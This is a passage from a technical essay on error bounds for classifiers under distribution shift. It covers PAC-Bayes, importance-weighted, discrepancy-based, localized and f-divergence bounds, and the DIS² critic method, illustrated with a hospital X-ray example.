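4. Surround both centers with Gaussian noise of the same σ.
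5. Compute the sample error and the bound on the source data that the prior never used.

The third step trains the posterior on the same images later used to evaluate the bound. This is valid because the inequality holds for every posterior, and the KL divergence term accounts for whatever the posterior learned from those images. The prior, however, must be independent of them.

Suppose that after the first epoch each weight of LeNet-5 moves by only 0.003. With σ = 0.03, the KL divergence is 300. With the remaining 35,000 images and γ = 1/2, the complexity term is 0.017 and the bound doubles the measured error. Raising γ to 0.9 lowers the multiplier to 1.11 but increases the complexity term to 0.048. Breitholtz and Johansson tried several values of γ and kept the best, dividing δ by the number of combinations tried so that the guarantee still held.

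### Four ways to charge for the shift

Under covariate shift and overlap, the weighted source error equals the target error exactly, if each mistake at an input x counts w(x) times, where w(x) is the importance weight. But McAllester's inequality requires losses between 0 and 1, and a weighted mistake can count as much as the largest weight, β. Breitholtz and Johansson divide the weighted loss by β, apply the inequality and multiply the result by β again:

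$$\varepsilon_T(\rho)\le\frac1\gamma\,\hat\varepsilon^{\,w}_S(\rho)+\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln\frac1\delta}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)m}$$

The largest weight therefore multiplies the whole complexity term. In both tasks β is about 11, so a complexity term of 0.2 becomes 2.2, and the 0.017 from the LeNet-5 example becomes 0.19. To keep the term below 0.1 with those 35,000 images, the KL divergence would have to stay below about 156.

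The 2016 bound by Germain and colleagues starts from an identity for two labels. Draw two classifiers from ρ. Whenever exactly one of them is wrong they disagree, and whenever both are wrong they agree. The average error is therefore half their disagreement rate d plus the rate e at which both make the same mistake:

$$\varepsilon(\rho)=\tfrac12\,d(\rho)+e(\rho)$$

Unlabeled target inputs are enough to measure the disagreement rate d on the target. The shared-mistake rate e on the target is at most β times its value on the source. With β = 11, if two draws disagree on 4% of target images and share mistakes on 3% of source images, the bound is 0.04/2 + 11 × 0.03 = 0.35 before any sample-size terms. This bound multiplies the source frequency of every shared mistake by 11, even on images that are rarer in the target. The importance-weighted bound is tighter because it multiplies each mistake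 by its own importance weight.

The additive bound from 2013 applies the same identity to both domains and, leaving out the sample terms, gives

$$\varepsilon_T(\rho)\le\varepsilon_S(\rho)+\tfrac12\,|d_T(\rho)-d_S(\rho)|+|e_T(\rho)-e_S(\rho)|$$

The last term requires target labels. With a small σ, two draws almost always agree, so both disagreement rates are close to 0 and the shared-mistake rate is close to the error. The last term is then nearly the difference between target and source error, which the bound was supposed to limit, so a tight result is not much of an achievement.

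The fourth bound adds the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the source error. The MMD uses a similarity formula, called a kernel, to compare the similarity of inputs within a domain with their similarity across domains. For the bound to apply, the kernel must be able to represent how the classifier's expected loss varies with the input. The bound doesn't strictly require overlap, but without it the hospital can't test whether the kernel meets this condition.

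### Two tasks that satisfy the assumptions

The digit task mixes MNIST with MNIST-M, which blends the same handwritten digits into patches of color photographs. The network only has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In the source, 1/12 of the zeros come from MNIST-M, and the share rises by 1/12 with each digit, up to 10/12 for the nines. The remaining images form the target. Zeros from MNIST-M are thus 11 times as common in the target as in the source, so the largest weight is 11.

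For the X-ray task, Breitholtz and Johansson combined two public collections. The source is the CheXpert collection plus a random 20% of ChestX-ray14, for a total of 246,072 images. The target is the other 89,696 images of ChestX-ray14. The network has to separate X-rays labeled "No Finding" from all others.

The weight of 11 makes the X-ray task look harder than it is. The target contains no CheXpert images, so their weight is 0, and all 22,424 source images from ChestX-ray14 have a weight of 11. The weighted source error is therefore the error on those 22,424 images, which are a random labeled sample of the target's own collection. A second hospital in this position would already have labeled thousands of its own X-rays.

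Since we know how the tasks were made, we can also work out how other bounds would perform on them with unlimited data. ChestX-ray14 images make up all of the X-ray target and 9.1% of the source. If the network can learn to recognize them, half the HΔH-divergence is 0.91, and the original bound is vacuous once source error and λ add up to 9%. For the digit task, total variation limits the same term to 0.42, so the original bound is useless there because of its sample-size terms.

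A bound from Wang and Mao's *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) does worse on the X-rays. For 0-1 error, the bound is the source error plus the square root of half the KL divergence from target to source. That divergence is ln 11, about 2.4, so the added term is 1.09 and the bound exceeds 1, which makes it vacuous, for every network. Wang and Mao also prove that their term is an upper limit on the difference between disagreement rates that Germain and colleagues use, and they recommend minimizing it in training.

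### What happened when the bounds were computed

Breitholtz and Johansson tested a fully connected network and two image networks, LeNet-5 and the much larger ResNet50. They shrank the X-rays to 32 by 32 pixels for most runs and repeated nearly all experiments with five random seeds.

Without data-dependent priors, all four bounds exceeded 1 on both tasks. With these priors, every bound became much tighter, and some fell below 1. The additive bound gave the lowest values, but it relied on target labels. The importance-weighted bound needs no target labels and was only slightly larger, often with nearly the same minimum. The 2016 bound was generally larger than either. The distance between source and target images dominated the MMD bound early in training. Breitholtz and Johansson computed this distance on the raw images, so training could not reduce it.

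These results are encouraging for the importance-weighted bound, but they depend on a setup with two labels, guaranteed overlap, and weights that Breitholtz and Johansson treated as perfectly known. They acknowledge that estimating the weights exactly may be infeasible for high-dimensional inputs, and that small errors in the weights can change the bound a lot. The guarantee also covers the random classifier, whereas a hospital would normally deploy a single network.

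The bounds generally weren't lowest when target error was lowest, so they weren't useful for deciding when to stop training. As training goes on, the posterior moves away from the prior and the bound rises, even while the network may still be improving. The bounds did tend to be lower for architectures that performed better, though Breitholtz and Johansson consider this inconclusive.

### How much of the gain comes from held-out data?

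The importance-weighted bound is tightest at a point in training when the prior and posterior nearly coincide. The random classifier is then close to one that has never seen the evaluation images, so the bound is close to an ordinary held-out test with importance weights. The bound is tighter than with the original priors, but much of the improvement seems to come from setting data aside.

The alternative is to hold those images out of training. If 35,000 source images are held out and the largest weight is 11, a standard inequality shows that, with 95% probability, the target error is at most 0.072 above the weighted error on those images. The bound in the LeNet-5 example doubled the error and added 0.19. The held-out bound also applies to the deployed network itself, but the network can't learn from the 35,000 images, which matters when labels are scarce.

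PAC-Bayes bounds also do worse in this comparison when there is no shift. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural* (2025) describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split. It also says that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, the approach becomes equivalent to such a split, but more complex. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the best bounds.

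On MNIST without shift, *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports upper limits of 8.8% to 9.4% on the error of deep convolutional networks whose test error is about 1%. The held-out method gives a limit near 2.2% with 10,000 test images. The PAC-Bayes bound can use all 60,000 training images and is far tighter than the VC bound, but it is still about nine times the test error. A shift with a largest weight of 11 would multiply whatever part of the gap between the bound and the test error comes from the complexity term.

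### More than two labels

The identity behind both bounds by Germain and colleagues fails with three or more labels. Shown a horse, one draw may answer "cat" and another "dog", so that they disagree although both are wrong. Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, therefore return to the triangle inequalities of the original bound and combine them with a PAC-Bayes term:

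$$\varepsilon_T(\rho)\le\hat\varepsilon_S(\rho)+\hat D+\hat\lambda+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln\frac{\sqrt{4m}}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

where m is the number of unlabeled target inputs, D̂ is half the HΔH-divergence between the two samples (or a smaller version that depends on the trained classifier), and λ̂ is the lowest sum of errors that one classifier can achieve on the samples. The target sample has true labels even though nobody has seen them. We can therefore apply PAC-Bayes to it directly and use the triangle inequalities on the samples alone.

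This removes the separate penalty for estimating the divergence, which was about 21 for a network with 60,000 weights. With a KL divergence of 300 and 50,000 target inputs, the square root is only 0.056. But the bound remains loose because the exact value of D̂ is still 1 for any network that can memorize the pooled samples. Sicilia and colleagues approximate D̂ by training networks, which can again underestimate it.

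Estimating averages over the posterior is another practical difficulty. Sicilia and colleagues point out that an average over k random draws is only an estimate, so a guarantee must add √(ln(2/δ)/2k) to it, which is 0.43 for k = 10 and δ = 0.05. Breitholtz and Johansson averaged over five pairs of draws without adding such a term, so their curves are estimates of the bounds. The term allows for the worst case, and draws from a narrow posterior should vary much less.

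Sicilia and colleagues also measured the gap between the random classifier's average error and the error of the network at its center. Over more than 4,000 experiments, the sum of the gaps on the source and target samples averaged 0.007. That is reassuring for anyone who wants to deploy the central network, but it isn't a guarantee, because checking the gap on the target requires target labels.

### When the weights must be learned

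Outside a constructed task, someone has to estimate the weights from unlabeled samples. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, train a network r to do this and split the resulting error in two:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)-\hat\varepsilon^{\,r}_S(h)=\mathbb E_S\big[(w-r)\,\ell_h\big]+\Big(\mathbb E_S\big[r\,\ell_h\big]-\hat\varepsilon^{\,r}_S(h)\Big)$$

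where ℓ_h is 1 when h makes a mistake and 0 otherwise. PAC-Bayes can limit the part in large parentheses, which shrinks as the labeled sample grows. The other part is a bias from wrong weights, and more source labels don't reduce it.

For instance, suppose the learned weight for the ChestX-ray14 images is 8 when it should be 11, and the diagnostic network is wrong on 20% of them. If the remaining weight falls on CheXpert images that the network gets right, the weighted error settles at about 14.5%, however many images the source has. True weights average 1 over the source, and Enabe and Provasi force the learned weights to do the same. This rules out some bad solutions but not this one, because the misplaced weight on CheXpert brings the average back to 1. Their method can also require reweighted source averages of chosen quantities to match the target averages, which would reveal the misplaced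 weight if one of those quantities differs between the collections.

Enabe and Provasi tested the method on synthetic Gaussian data, where the true weights are known, and on public tabular data with natural shifts. It lowered target error compared with unweighted training and with older ways of estimating the weights. In one case, the version of the bound for a fixed sample size covered the true error less often than it should, and coverage across the data splits tracked the size of the change in label proportions. They conclude that the covariate-shift assumption failed there and that the bound itself is sound. That seems right, but a user without target labels would not have known that the bound was unreliable on this split.

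The importance-weighted bound multiplies by the largest weight, so it is infinite when the weights have no maximum, even if they are known exactly. Suppose source inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, target inputs follow one with mean 1, and both have standard deviation 1. The two distributions overlap heavily, but the weight at x is e^(x − 1/2), which grows without limit, so the bound is infinite for every classifier. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops estimators for such weights. These may help with adaptation, but the bound would remain infinite.

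The problem is worse for high-dimensional inputs. If 1,000 independent measurements each shift by a tenth of their standard deviation, a difference too small to notice in any one of them, the average squared weight is e^10, or about 22,000. The usual rule divides the sample size by this average, so 50,000 source examples are equivalent to about two examples from the target. Breitholtz and Johansson cite a result that overlap vanishes in high dimensions even when Gaussian distributions differ only slightly in their means. Overlap does hold by definition when the target is a subgroup of the source, such as the women among all patients with some condition.

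Two other recent methods don't attempt guarantees without target labels. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a PAC-Bayes adaptation bound as a training objective for adjusting forecasts after deployment, and acknowledges that the term for label mismatch can't be estimated without target labels. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) takes its prior from a source dataset with 1,102 examples and evaluates the bound on a target dataset with 280 labeled examples. When the error rates on the two datasets are similar, the bound tightens as if the target sample were larger. The second hospital could use a similar method once it had labeled a few hundred X-rays.

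### Does a loose divergence still rank shifts?

A distance could be useless as a bound but still help identify which of several hospitals is the riskiest place to use a network. *To Annotate or Not?* (Elsahar and Gallé, 2019) compares H-divergence with confidence-based measures and reverse classification accuracy as ways to predict how much accuracy language models lose in a new domain. The best predictions of the drop had errors of 2.15% for sentiment classification and 0.89% for part-of-speech tagging, but H-divergence alone may not predict it that well.

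*Domain Divergences* (2020) correlated 12 distance measures with the drop in performance across 130 adaptation scenarios in three language tasks. Measures that compare higher-order statistics of contextual word representations did best, though simpler measures based on word frequencies were also reliable. So the choice of representation also matters for ranking, as it did for the tagger in 2006.

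Sicilia and colleagues provide the most direct test of the HΔH-divergence with networks. They approximated it for many combinations of source, target and model, and computed its rank correlation with the absolute difference between source and target error (1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no correlation). They repeated the test with a divergence that fixes the trained classifier as one of the two classifiers being compared.

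| Data | HΔH-divergence | With the trained classifier fixed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Digits | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Discourse relations in text | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| PACS and Office-Home images | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Amazon reviews | −0.05 | 0.41 |

For comparison, a recent statistic for detecting shift had a correlation of 0.29 over all the data. The 0.54 is respectable, but the pooled data include pairs of samples from the same distribution and, for digits, transfers to random data. Distinguishing these cases from ordinary shifts is easier than ranking four plausible hospitals. Within individual groups of datasets, the correlation ranges from zero to 0.70.

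The result for Amazon reviews is the most surprising, because Ben-David and colleagues had found that the computed bound followed the true error on such reviews. But they varied the mix of training data for a fixed pair of domains, and their bound included the training error. Sicilia and colleagues ranked different domain pairs and models by divergence alone, which is closer to what a hospital comparing sites would have to do.

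The HΔH-divergence can't help anyone choose between models from the same H because, as Sicilia and colleagues note, it has the same value for a carefully trained network as for a randomly initialized one.

In *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020) instead estimate a model's target error by how much it disagrees with other models adapted to the target. They report that this gave more accurate estimates than the HΔH-divergence and confidence scores on reviews, digits and photographs of office objects. Their approach relies on at least some of the adapted models being good on the target, which again unlabeled data cannot confirm.

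## How much tighter is a bound for one trained classifier than for the whole class?

The HΔH-divergence has the same value for every network in H because it takes the worst case over all pairs of classifiers in H. But the proof of the bound needs only one pair, the evaluated classifier h and the best joint classifier h*. The second hospital knows h but not h*, so it has to take the worst case over only one classifier instead of two.

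### One partner instead of a pair

The fixed-classifier discrepancy keeps h in place and searches H for the partner with the largest disagreement discrepancy:

$$\Delta_H(h)=\sup_{h'\in H}\big[\varepsilon_T(h,h')-\varepsilon_S(h,h')\big]$$

It is never negative, because h is one of its own possible partners and never disagrees with itself. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, call it the disparity discrepancy. The resulting bound follows from the same triangle inequalities as before:

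$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)+\Delta_H(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\Delta_H(h)+\lambda$$

In the first threshold example, the source covers [0, 1], the target covers [0.5, 1.5], and the learned and true thresholds are 0.30 and 0.31. The divergence term was 0.5, but no pair of thresholds that reaches this value includes the learned one. Among pairs that do include it, the largest difference between source and target disagreement comes from pairing it with the threshold at 1.5. These two disagree on all of the target and 70% of the source, so the discrepancy falls to 0.3 and the bound falls from 0.51 to 0.31.

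The gain is larger when the target covers [1, 2], where the original bound was a vacuous 1.01. The worst-case classifier to compare with the learned one is now the threshold at 2, which again disagrees with it on all of the target and 70% of the source, so the bound is 0.31. Most of this gain comes from dropping the absolute value. The threshold at 1 disagrees with the learned one on 70% of the source and none of the target, and the absolute value would count that difference as 0.7.

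If the absolute value is kept, fixing one threshold at the learned one reduces the term by at most half. The interval between any two thresholds is the sum or difference of the intervals from each to the learned threshold, so at least one of those intervals must have a gap at least half as large as the pair's.

### Partners that fit the source

The threshold at 1.5 is a poor candidate for the true rule. It contradicts the learned threshold on 70% of source X-rays, and the source labels show that the learned threshold is wrong on only 1%. Localization excludes such partners by restricting the supremum to classifiers that nearly agree with h on the source:

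$$\Delta_{H,r}(h)=\sup_{h'\in H:\;\varepsilon_S(h,h')\le r}\big[\varepsilon_T(h,h')-\varepsilon_S(h,h')\big]$$

With r = 0.02, the admitted partners are the thresholds from 0.28 to 0.32. They all give the same labels as the learned threshold above 0.5, where the target inputs lie. The localized discrepancy is therefore 0 and the bound is 0.01. (Asking directly for the largest target disagreement with any admitted partner gives 0, the true target error.)

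The proof applies the supremum only to h*, so the restriction is valid whenever the admitted set contains h*. In the example, h* is the true threshold, which disagrees with the learned one on 1% of the source. In general, the rate at which two classifiers disagree on the source is at most the sum of their source errors, so a radius of ε_S(h) + λ always suffices. If the hospital measures a source error of 0.05 and assumes that λ is at most 0.08, it can set the radius r to 0.13. The last term of the bound already requires that assumption about λ.

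A radius that is too small can make the bound false. Suppose that every target patient in the first example is healthy. The best joint classifier is then the threshold at 1.5, which is wrong on 69% of the source and none of the target, so λ is 0.69. The learned threshold mislabels every target X-ray, so its true error is 1, but with r = 0.02 the bound would be 0.01 + 0 + 0.69 = 0.70. A radius of 0.01 + 0.69 = 0.70 admits the threshold at 1.5, which raises the discrepancy to 0.3 and the bound to 1. We could instead keep the small radius and replace λ with the lowest joint error inside the admitted set, which is 1. The bound then becomes 1.01.

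Localization also doesn't always lower a valid bound. In the brightness example, one band holds 5% of the source and 45% of the target. If the learned threshold is at one edge of that band, a second threshold at the other edge disagrees with it on only 5% of the source. A radius of 0.13 includes this second threshold, so the discrepancy remains 0.40 and the bound remains 0.53.

Localization also makes the direction of transfer matter. *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* gave the earlier example of straight-line classifiers with a source spread over a square and a target along the horizontal segment through its middle. The pairwise term is 1 in both directions. Suppose the true boundary is vertical and the learned one is a vertical line 0.01 away. Any line that disagrees with the learned one on at most 2% of the square disagrees with it on no larger a share of the segment, so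 the localized discrepancy is 0 and the bound falls from 1.01 to 0.01. If the segment is the source instead, a nearly horizontal line can cross it at the same point as the learned boundary. The two lines then agree on the whole segment but disagree on almost half of the square, so the discrepancy is about 0.5.

### Fixing the best source classifier

Kuroki, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on Source-guided Discrepancy*, fix a different member of the pair: h_S, the classifier in H with the lowest source error. Their source-guided discrepancy is

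$$\varsigma_H(S,T)=\sup_{h'\in H}\big|\varepsilon_T(h_S,h')-\varepsilon_S(h_S,h')\big|$$

and, with h_T for the classifier in H that has the lowest target error, it gives

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_T(h_T)+\varepsilon_S(h,h_S)+\varepsilon_T(h_S,h_T)+\varsigma_H(S,T)$$

The discrepancy is never larger than half the HΔH-divergence. In the first threshold example, where h_S is the true threshold, the discrepancy is 0.31 and the bound is 0.32. The discrepancy is the same for every h, so it can help a hospital choose between several sources of training data, but not between two networks trained on the same source.

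Its main practical advantage is that we can estimate it by training an ordinary classifier. We label each source input with h_S's prediction and each target input with the opposite label. A classifier h′ then has an error of ε_S(h_S, h′) on the source inputs and 1 − ε_T(h_S, h′) on the target inputs. These errors add up to 1 minus the disagreement discrepancy, so the classifier with the lowest sum has the largest discrepancy. The absolute value makes no difference if H contains the reverse of every classifier, because reversing h′ only changes the sign of the discrepancy.

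The same procedure works for any fixed classifier, including the one under evaluation. Minimizing the number of errors exactly is still computationally hard, so Kuroki and colleagues train with an easier substitute, such as the hinge loss, and count errors only at the end. For a support vector machine, training time grows at most with the cube of the number of examples. The most efficient method they could offer for the pairwise discrepancy takes time that grows with the eighth power of the sum of the number of examples and the number of dimensions.

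They first tested the measure on points in the plane, using linear classifiers. Each domain had two classes of 200 points. In the first source domain, the classes were on the left and right, as in the target, but two units lower. In the second, the classes were mostly one above the other.

| | First source | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| Source-guided discrepancy | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Half the H-divergence | 0.69 | 0.49 |
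| Target error after training on that source | 0.00 | 0.49 |

The H-divergence is smaller for the wrong source, because a line can separate the first source from the target fairly well even though the same rule labels both. Because the target labels are known here, we can also compute the full bound, apart from sampling error. It is about 0.27 for a classifier that makes no target errors and about 0.98 for the one that misclassifies 49% of target examples. The new measure therefore ranks the two sources correctly, but the bound is still loose.

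In a second test, the target was MNIST and the task was to tell odd digits from even. The candidate sources were five grayscale MNIST-M samples and five noisier versions of them. With enough examples, the source-guided discrepancy mostly ranked the clean sources first. The H-divergence could not rank the sources, because a logistic regression could always separate source from target, which made half the H-divergence equal to 1 for all ten. These results are for linear models, and a deep network class contains far more classifiers to compare with the trained one.

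Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, also improve on the pairwise discrepancy. They start with an algorithm that reweights the training losses to make this discrepancy small, and replace its fixed weights with a more flexible scheme. They report better bounds and experimental results. According to Kuroki and colleagues, however, the theory covers only regression and doesn't carry over to binary classification.

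### Margins

A network gives each label a score and predicts the label with the highest one. Counting disagreements discards the scores and provides no useful gradient for training, so Zhang and colleagues replace the count with a margin loss. The margin of a scoring function f at label y is half the difference between its score for y and its highest score for any other label. The loss is 1 if the margin is 0 or negative, falls linearly as the margin increases from 0 to ρ, and is 0 if the margin is at least ρ.

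The margin disparity discrepancy compares h with a partner f′ using the margin loss of f′ at the label h predicts. If f′ prefers that label by a margin of ρ/4, the input counts as 0.75 of a disagreement. The discrepancy is the largest difference, over all f′, between the target and source averages of this loss. The bound has the same form as before, with margin losses in the source error and in λ, and it holds for any number of labels.

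These changes make the supremum easier to search for, but they don't necessarily make the bound smaller. The margin loss is at least as large as the 0-1 loss, so the source-error term and λ can't get smaller. The discrepancy can rise or fall, because it is the difference between two averages that can both increase.

The sample-size terms are also large. One of them is 2k²/ρ times the Rademacher complexity of the individual score functions, where k is the number of labels. Office-31, a standard set of pictures of office objects, has 31 categories. With ρ = 1, the factor is therefore 1,922, and the term exceeds 1 unless the complexity is below about 0.0005. A larger ρ shrinks this term but raises the margin losses. Zhang and colleagues describe this trade-off and call their bound more informative than those based on 0-1 loss, which can be true for a class with small complexity but not for a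 network that fits random labels with a wide margin.

### Disagreement rates in an f-divergence

An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are by averaging a convex function of their density ratio. The KL divergence is one example. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, restrict such divergences to what a fixed classifier and its partners can detect. For KL and 0-1 loss, their definition is

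$$D_H(h)=\sup_{h'\in H,\;t}\Big[t\,a_T-\ln\big(1-a_S+a_S e^{t}\big)\Big],\qquad a_T=\varepsilon_T(h,h'),\;a_S=\varepsilon_S(h,h')$$

where t is a scaling parameter. For a given partner, the best t turns the bracket into the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability a_T and one with probability a_S. The bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\sqrt{2D_H(h)}+\lambda$$

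This improves on a bound that uses the full KL divergence between the input distributions. In the first threshold example, the KL divergence is infinite because some target inputs never occur in the source, but D_H is 0.357, attained by the partner at 1.5.

The square root of twice 0.357 is 0.84, which gives a bound of 0.85, far above the 0.31 from the plain difference. By Pinsker's inequality, the difference a_T − a_S is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the two coins, so the KL form without localization can never give a tighter bound than the fixed-classifier discrepancy. If a partner disagrees with h on some of the target and none of the source, D_H is infinite.

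The KL form becomes more useful after localization. Wang and Mao admit only partners whose source error is at most r and require t to be at least 0, so that disagreement counts only when it is more frequent on the target. They then replace the square root with a linear term:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\frac{D_r(h)}{C_1}+C_2R_r(h)+\lambda_r$$

Here D_r is the localized divergence, R_r is the largest source disagreement between h and an admitted partner, and λ_r is the lowest joint error in the admitted set. For KL, the inequality holds for any positive constants with

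$$e^{C_1}-C_1-1\le C_1C_2$$

With C₂ = 1, C₁ can be about 1.26. If D_r is 0.01 and R_r is 0.02, the square-root form adds 0.14 to the source error and λ_r, while the linear form adds 0.028. If D_r shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the linear term does too, whereas the square root shrinks only as 1/√n. This is what "fast rate" means in the paper.

For large admitted sets, Wang and Mao allow more generous constants, such as C₁ = 3.74 with C₂ = 0.1, but these fail in a simple case. Suppose h has only one partner besides itself, and the two disagree on 10% of the source and 30% of the target. D_r is then 0.154, and the formula gives an upper limit on target disagreement of 0.27 × 0.154 + 1.1 × 0.10 = 0.15, half the actual value. The mistake is in the step where the proof replaces a squared disagreement rate with an upper bound, even though the rate is multiplied by a negative factor. With C₂ = 0.1,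 the condition above allows a C₁ of only about 0.19.

Their worked example uses the same constants, and localization reduces the added terms to 0.038. The source covers [0, 1], the target covers [0, 2], and the thresholds in H run from 0 to 1/2. The true and learned thresholds are both 1/2. Every other threshold in H disagrees with the learned one half as often on the target as on the source, so the fixed-classifier discrepancy is already 0 without localization.

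The fast rate for the target sample has another problem. The analysis assumes that the variance of disagreement on the target is of order r, but r limits only source errors. If every source X-ray is healthy, the thresholds at 1 and 1.5 both have a source error of 0, yet they can disagree on half of the target.

The first threshold example shows how much the choice of discrepancy matters when nothing else changes:

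| Discrepancy | Added to source error | Bound (true target error is 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pair in H | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Best source classifier fixed | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Evaluated classifier fixed | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Evaluated classifier fixed, KL form | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Evaluated classifier fixed, partners within 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |

### What the network experiments measured

Wang and Mao used their discrepancy to train networks. Their method resembles DANN but replaces the domain classifier with a second label classifier, trained to maximize the discrepancy. On Office-31, a weighted sum of the KL version in both directions reached an average target accuracy of 90.1% over six transfers, compared with 88.9% for the margin disparity discrepancy, 82.2% for DANN, and 76.1% for a network without adaptation.

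They also tried a version with the absolute value, which an earlier theory of this kind included but its algorithm left out, and the estimated divergence exploded during training. Searching for the best t was no better than setting it to 1.

These experiments are good evidence that a discrepancy with one fixed classifier is a useful training objective. They provide little evidence about how tight the bounds are, because the reported results include accuracies and estimated divergences but no value for a complete bound. The search also covers only partner classifiers that share the encoder's features, so the matching λ is the joint error on those features. This error can be large even when λ for the original inputs is 0, as in the example where the encoder matched opposite labels.

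Sicilia and colleagues' ranking test is a more direct comparison, and there fixing the trained classifier improved the overall correlation only slightly.

### Limiting partners by their error

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, localize a divergence for a different purpose. They ask how many domains (here, hospitals) a learner must collect labeled data from before its classifier has an error of at most τ on nearly all others. That number grows roughly in proportion to the domain shattering dimension, which is the largest number of domains for which, however we divide them into two groups, some classifier in H has an error below τ − α on every domain in one group and above τ on every domain in the other.

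To relate this dimension to domain adaptation, they define a divergence between two labeled domains:

$$d_{H,\tau}(S,T)=\sup_{h\in H:\;\min\{\varepsilon_S(h),\,\varepsilon_T(h)\}\le\tau}\big|\varepsilon_S(h)-\varepsilon_T(h)\big|$$

The measure no longer counts a classifier that does badly in both domains, however much its two error rates differ. If every domain is within α/2 of one of a few reference domains by this measure, the shattering dimension is at most the number of reference domains.

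In Hanneke and Kpotufe's threshold problem, the source covers [0, 2], the target covers [0, 1], and the true threshold is 1/2. Over all thresholds, the source and target error rates differ by up to 0.25. Keeping only thresholds with a source error of at most τ = 0.02 reduces this divergence to 0.02, because their target error is twice their source error.

In the first threshold example, the refinement doesn't reduce the divergence. The threshold at 0 has a source error of 0.31 and a target error of 0, so it passes the test at any τ and the divergence stays at 0.31. A test on source error alone would have excluded it. Dwork and colleagues need the symmetric test because their argument goes both from source to target and from target to source. Their divergence also uses the error rates in both domains, so the second hospital can't compute it without target labels.

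### Partners that recognize the hospital

Localization looks powerful for thresholds because two thresholds that nearly agree on the source can't differ much just beyond it. Networks don't have this restriction. Suppose a network can recognize the second hospital's X-rays by their dark edges. A large enough network can then copy h on all other X-rays and give the opposite answer on these. It agrees with h on nearly all of the source and disagrees on nearly all of the target, so it passes any reasonable localization test and the discrepancy is close to 1.

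On the interval with 100 alternating source and target cells, the gain from fixing the trained classifier depends on how many switches H allows. The learned threshold is 0.30, and H contains every rule that starts with the label 0 and switches at most 50 times. The worst pair of rules in H gave a term of 1. If one of the two rules must be the learned threshold, the other can disagree with it on at most 26 target cells while agreeing on every source cell, so the term is 0.52 and the bound falls from 1.02 to 0.54. Localization doesn't lower the bound further, because the two rules already agree on every source cell. If H allows 98 switches, the other rule can disagree on all 50 target cells, and the term is 1 again even at a localization radius of zero.

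Memorization is still a problem with finite samples. A network that can fit any labels on the pooled images can copy h on the source sample and reverse it on the target sample, which makes the sample discrepancy 1 whatever the true shift. The bound must also hold uniformly over the partners, so fixing h in advance doesn't reduce the sampling term much. The disagreement regions then have the same VC dimension as H, half what the earlier calculation allowed for. For a dimension of 60,000 and 50,000 unlabeled images per hospital, this lowers the sampling term from about 21 to about 15. Kuroki and colleagues derive identical sample-size terms for their discrepancy and the pairwise one.

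The joint error λ also remains in the bound. Zhang and colleagues point out that λ can be small if the class is rich enough, but such a class also contains the partners that push the discrepancy towards 1. Wang and Mao show that Zhao and colleagues' direct comparison of the two label rules can replace λ here too, if H is rich enough to approximate both rules, but that comparison also depends on target labels.

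Even with λ known, a hospital would have to search the admitted set for the worst partner. That set is a short interval for thresholds but a region of weight space for a network. The region's edge and the discrepancy both depend on counts of disagreements, so a training method needs substitutes for these counts. Like the search for the worst pair, this search may miss the worst partner and give a limit below the true error.

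## Can a second classifier trained to disagree supply a usable bound?

In their DIS² method, Rosenfeld and Garg train one simple classifier, the critic, to agree with the network on source data and disagree with it on target data. They accept that training may not find the classifier with the largest discrepancy, which is its rate of disagreement with the network on target data minus the rate on source data. They assume only that the true labels' discrepancy is no larger than the critic's. Under this assumption, the upper bounds on target error for many deep networks are well below 100%.

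### What the critic stands in for

Instead of the best joint classifier, DIS² compares the trained network h with the true labeling rule y*, which labels both source and target. A network's error is the rate at which it disagrees with y*, so the disagreement discrepancy Δ (target disagreement minus source disagreement) connects the two errors exactly:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)=\varepsilon_S(h)+\Delta(h,y^*)$$

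This argument uses neither a triangle inequality nor λ. In the first threshold example, the source error of 0.01 and the discrepancy of −0.01 add up to the correct target error of 0.

The second hospital doesn't know y*, so it trains a critic h′ and assumes that

$$\Delta(h,y^*)\le\Delta(h,h')$$

The target error is then at most ε_S(h) + Δ(h, h′). The critic doesn't have to resemble the true rule, as long as its discrepancy is at least as large as the true rule's, so the class of critics can be small. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, whose scores are weighted sums of the network's last-layer features or of its logits (the network's score for each label). They cite evidence that a new linear layer on existing features often gives good accuracy under shift, so this class may well contain a rule close to the true one.

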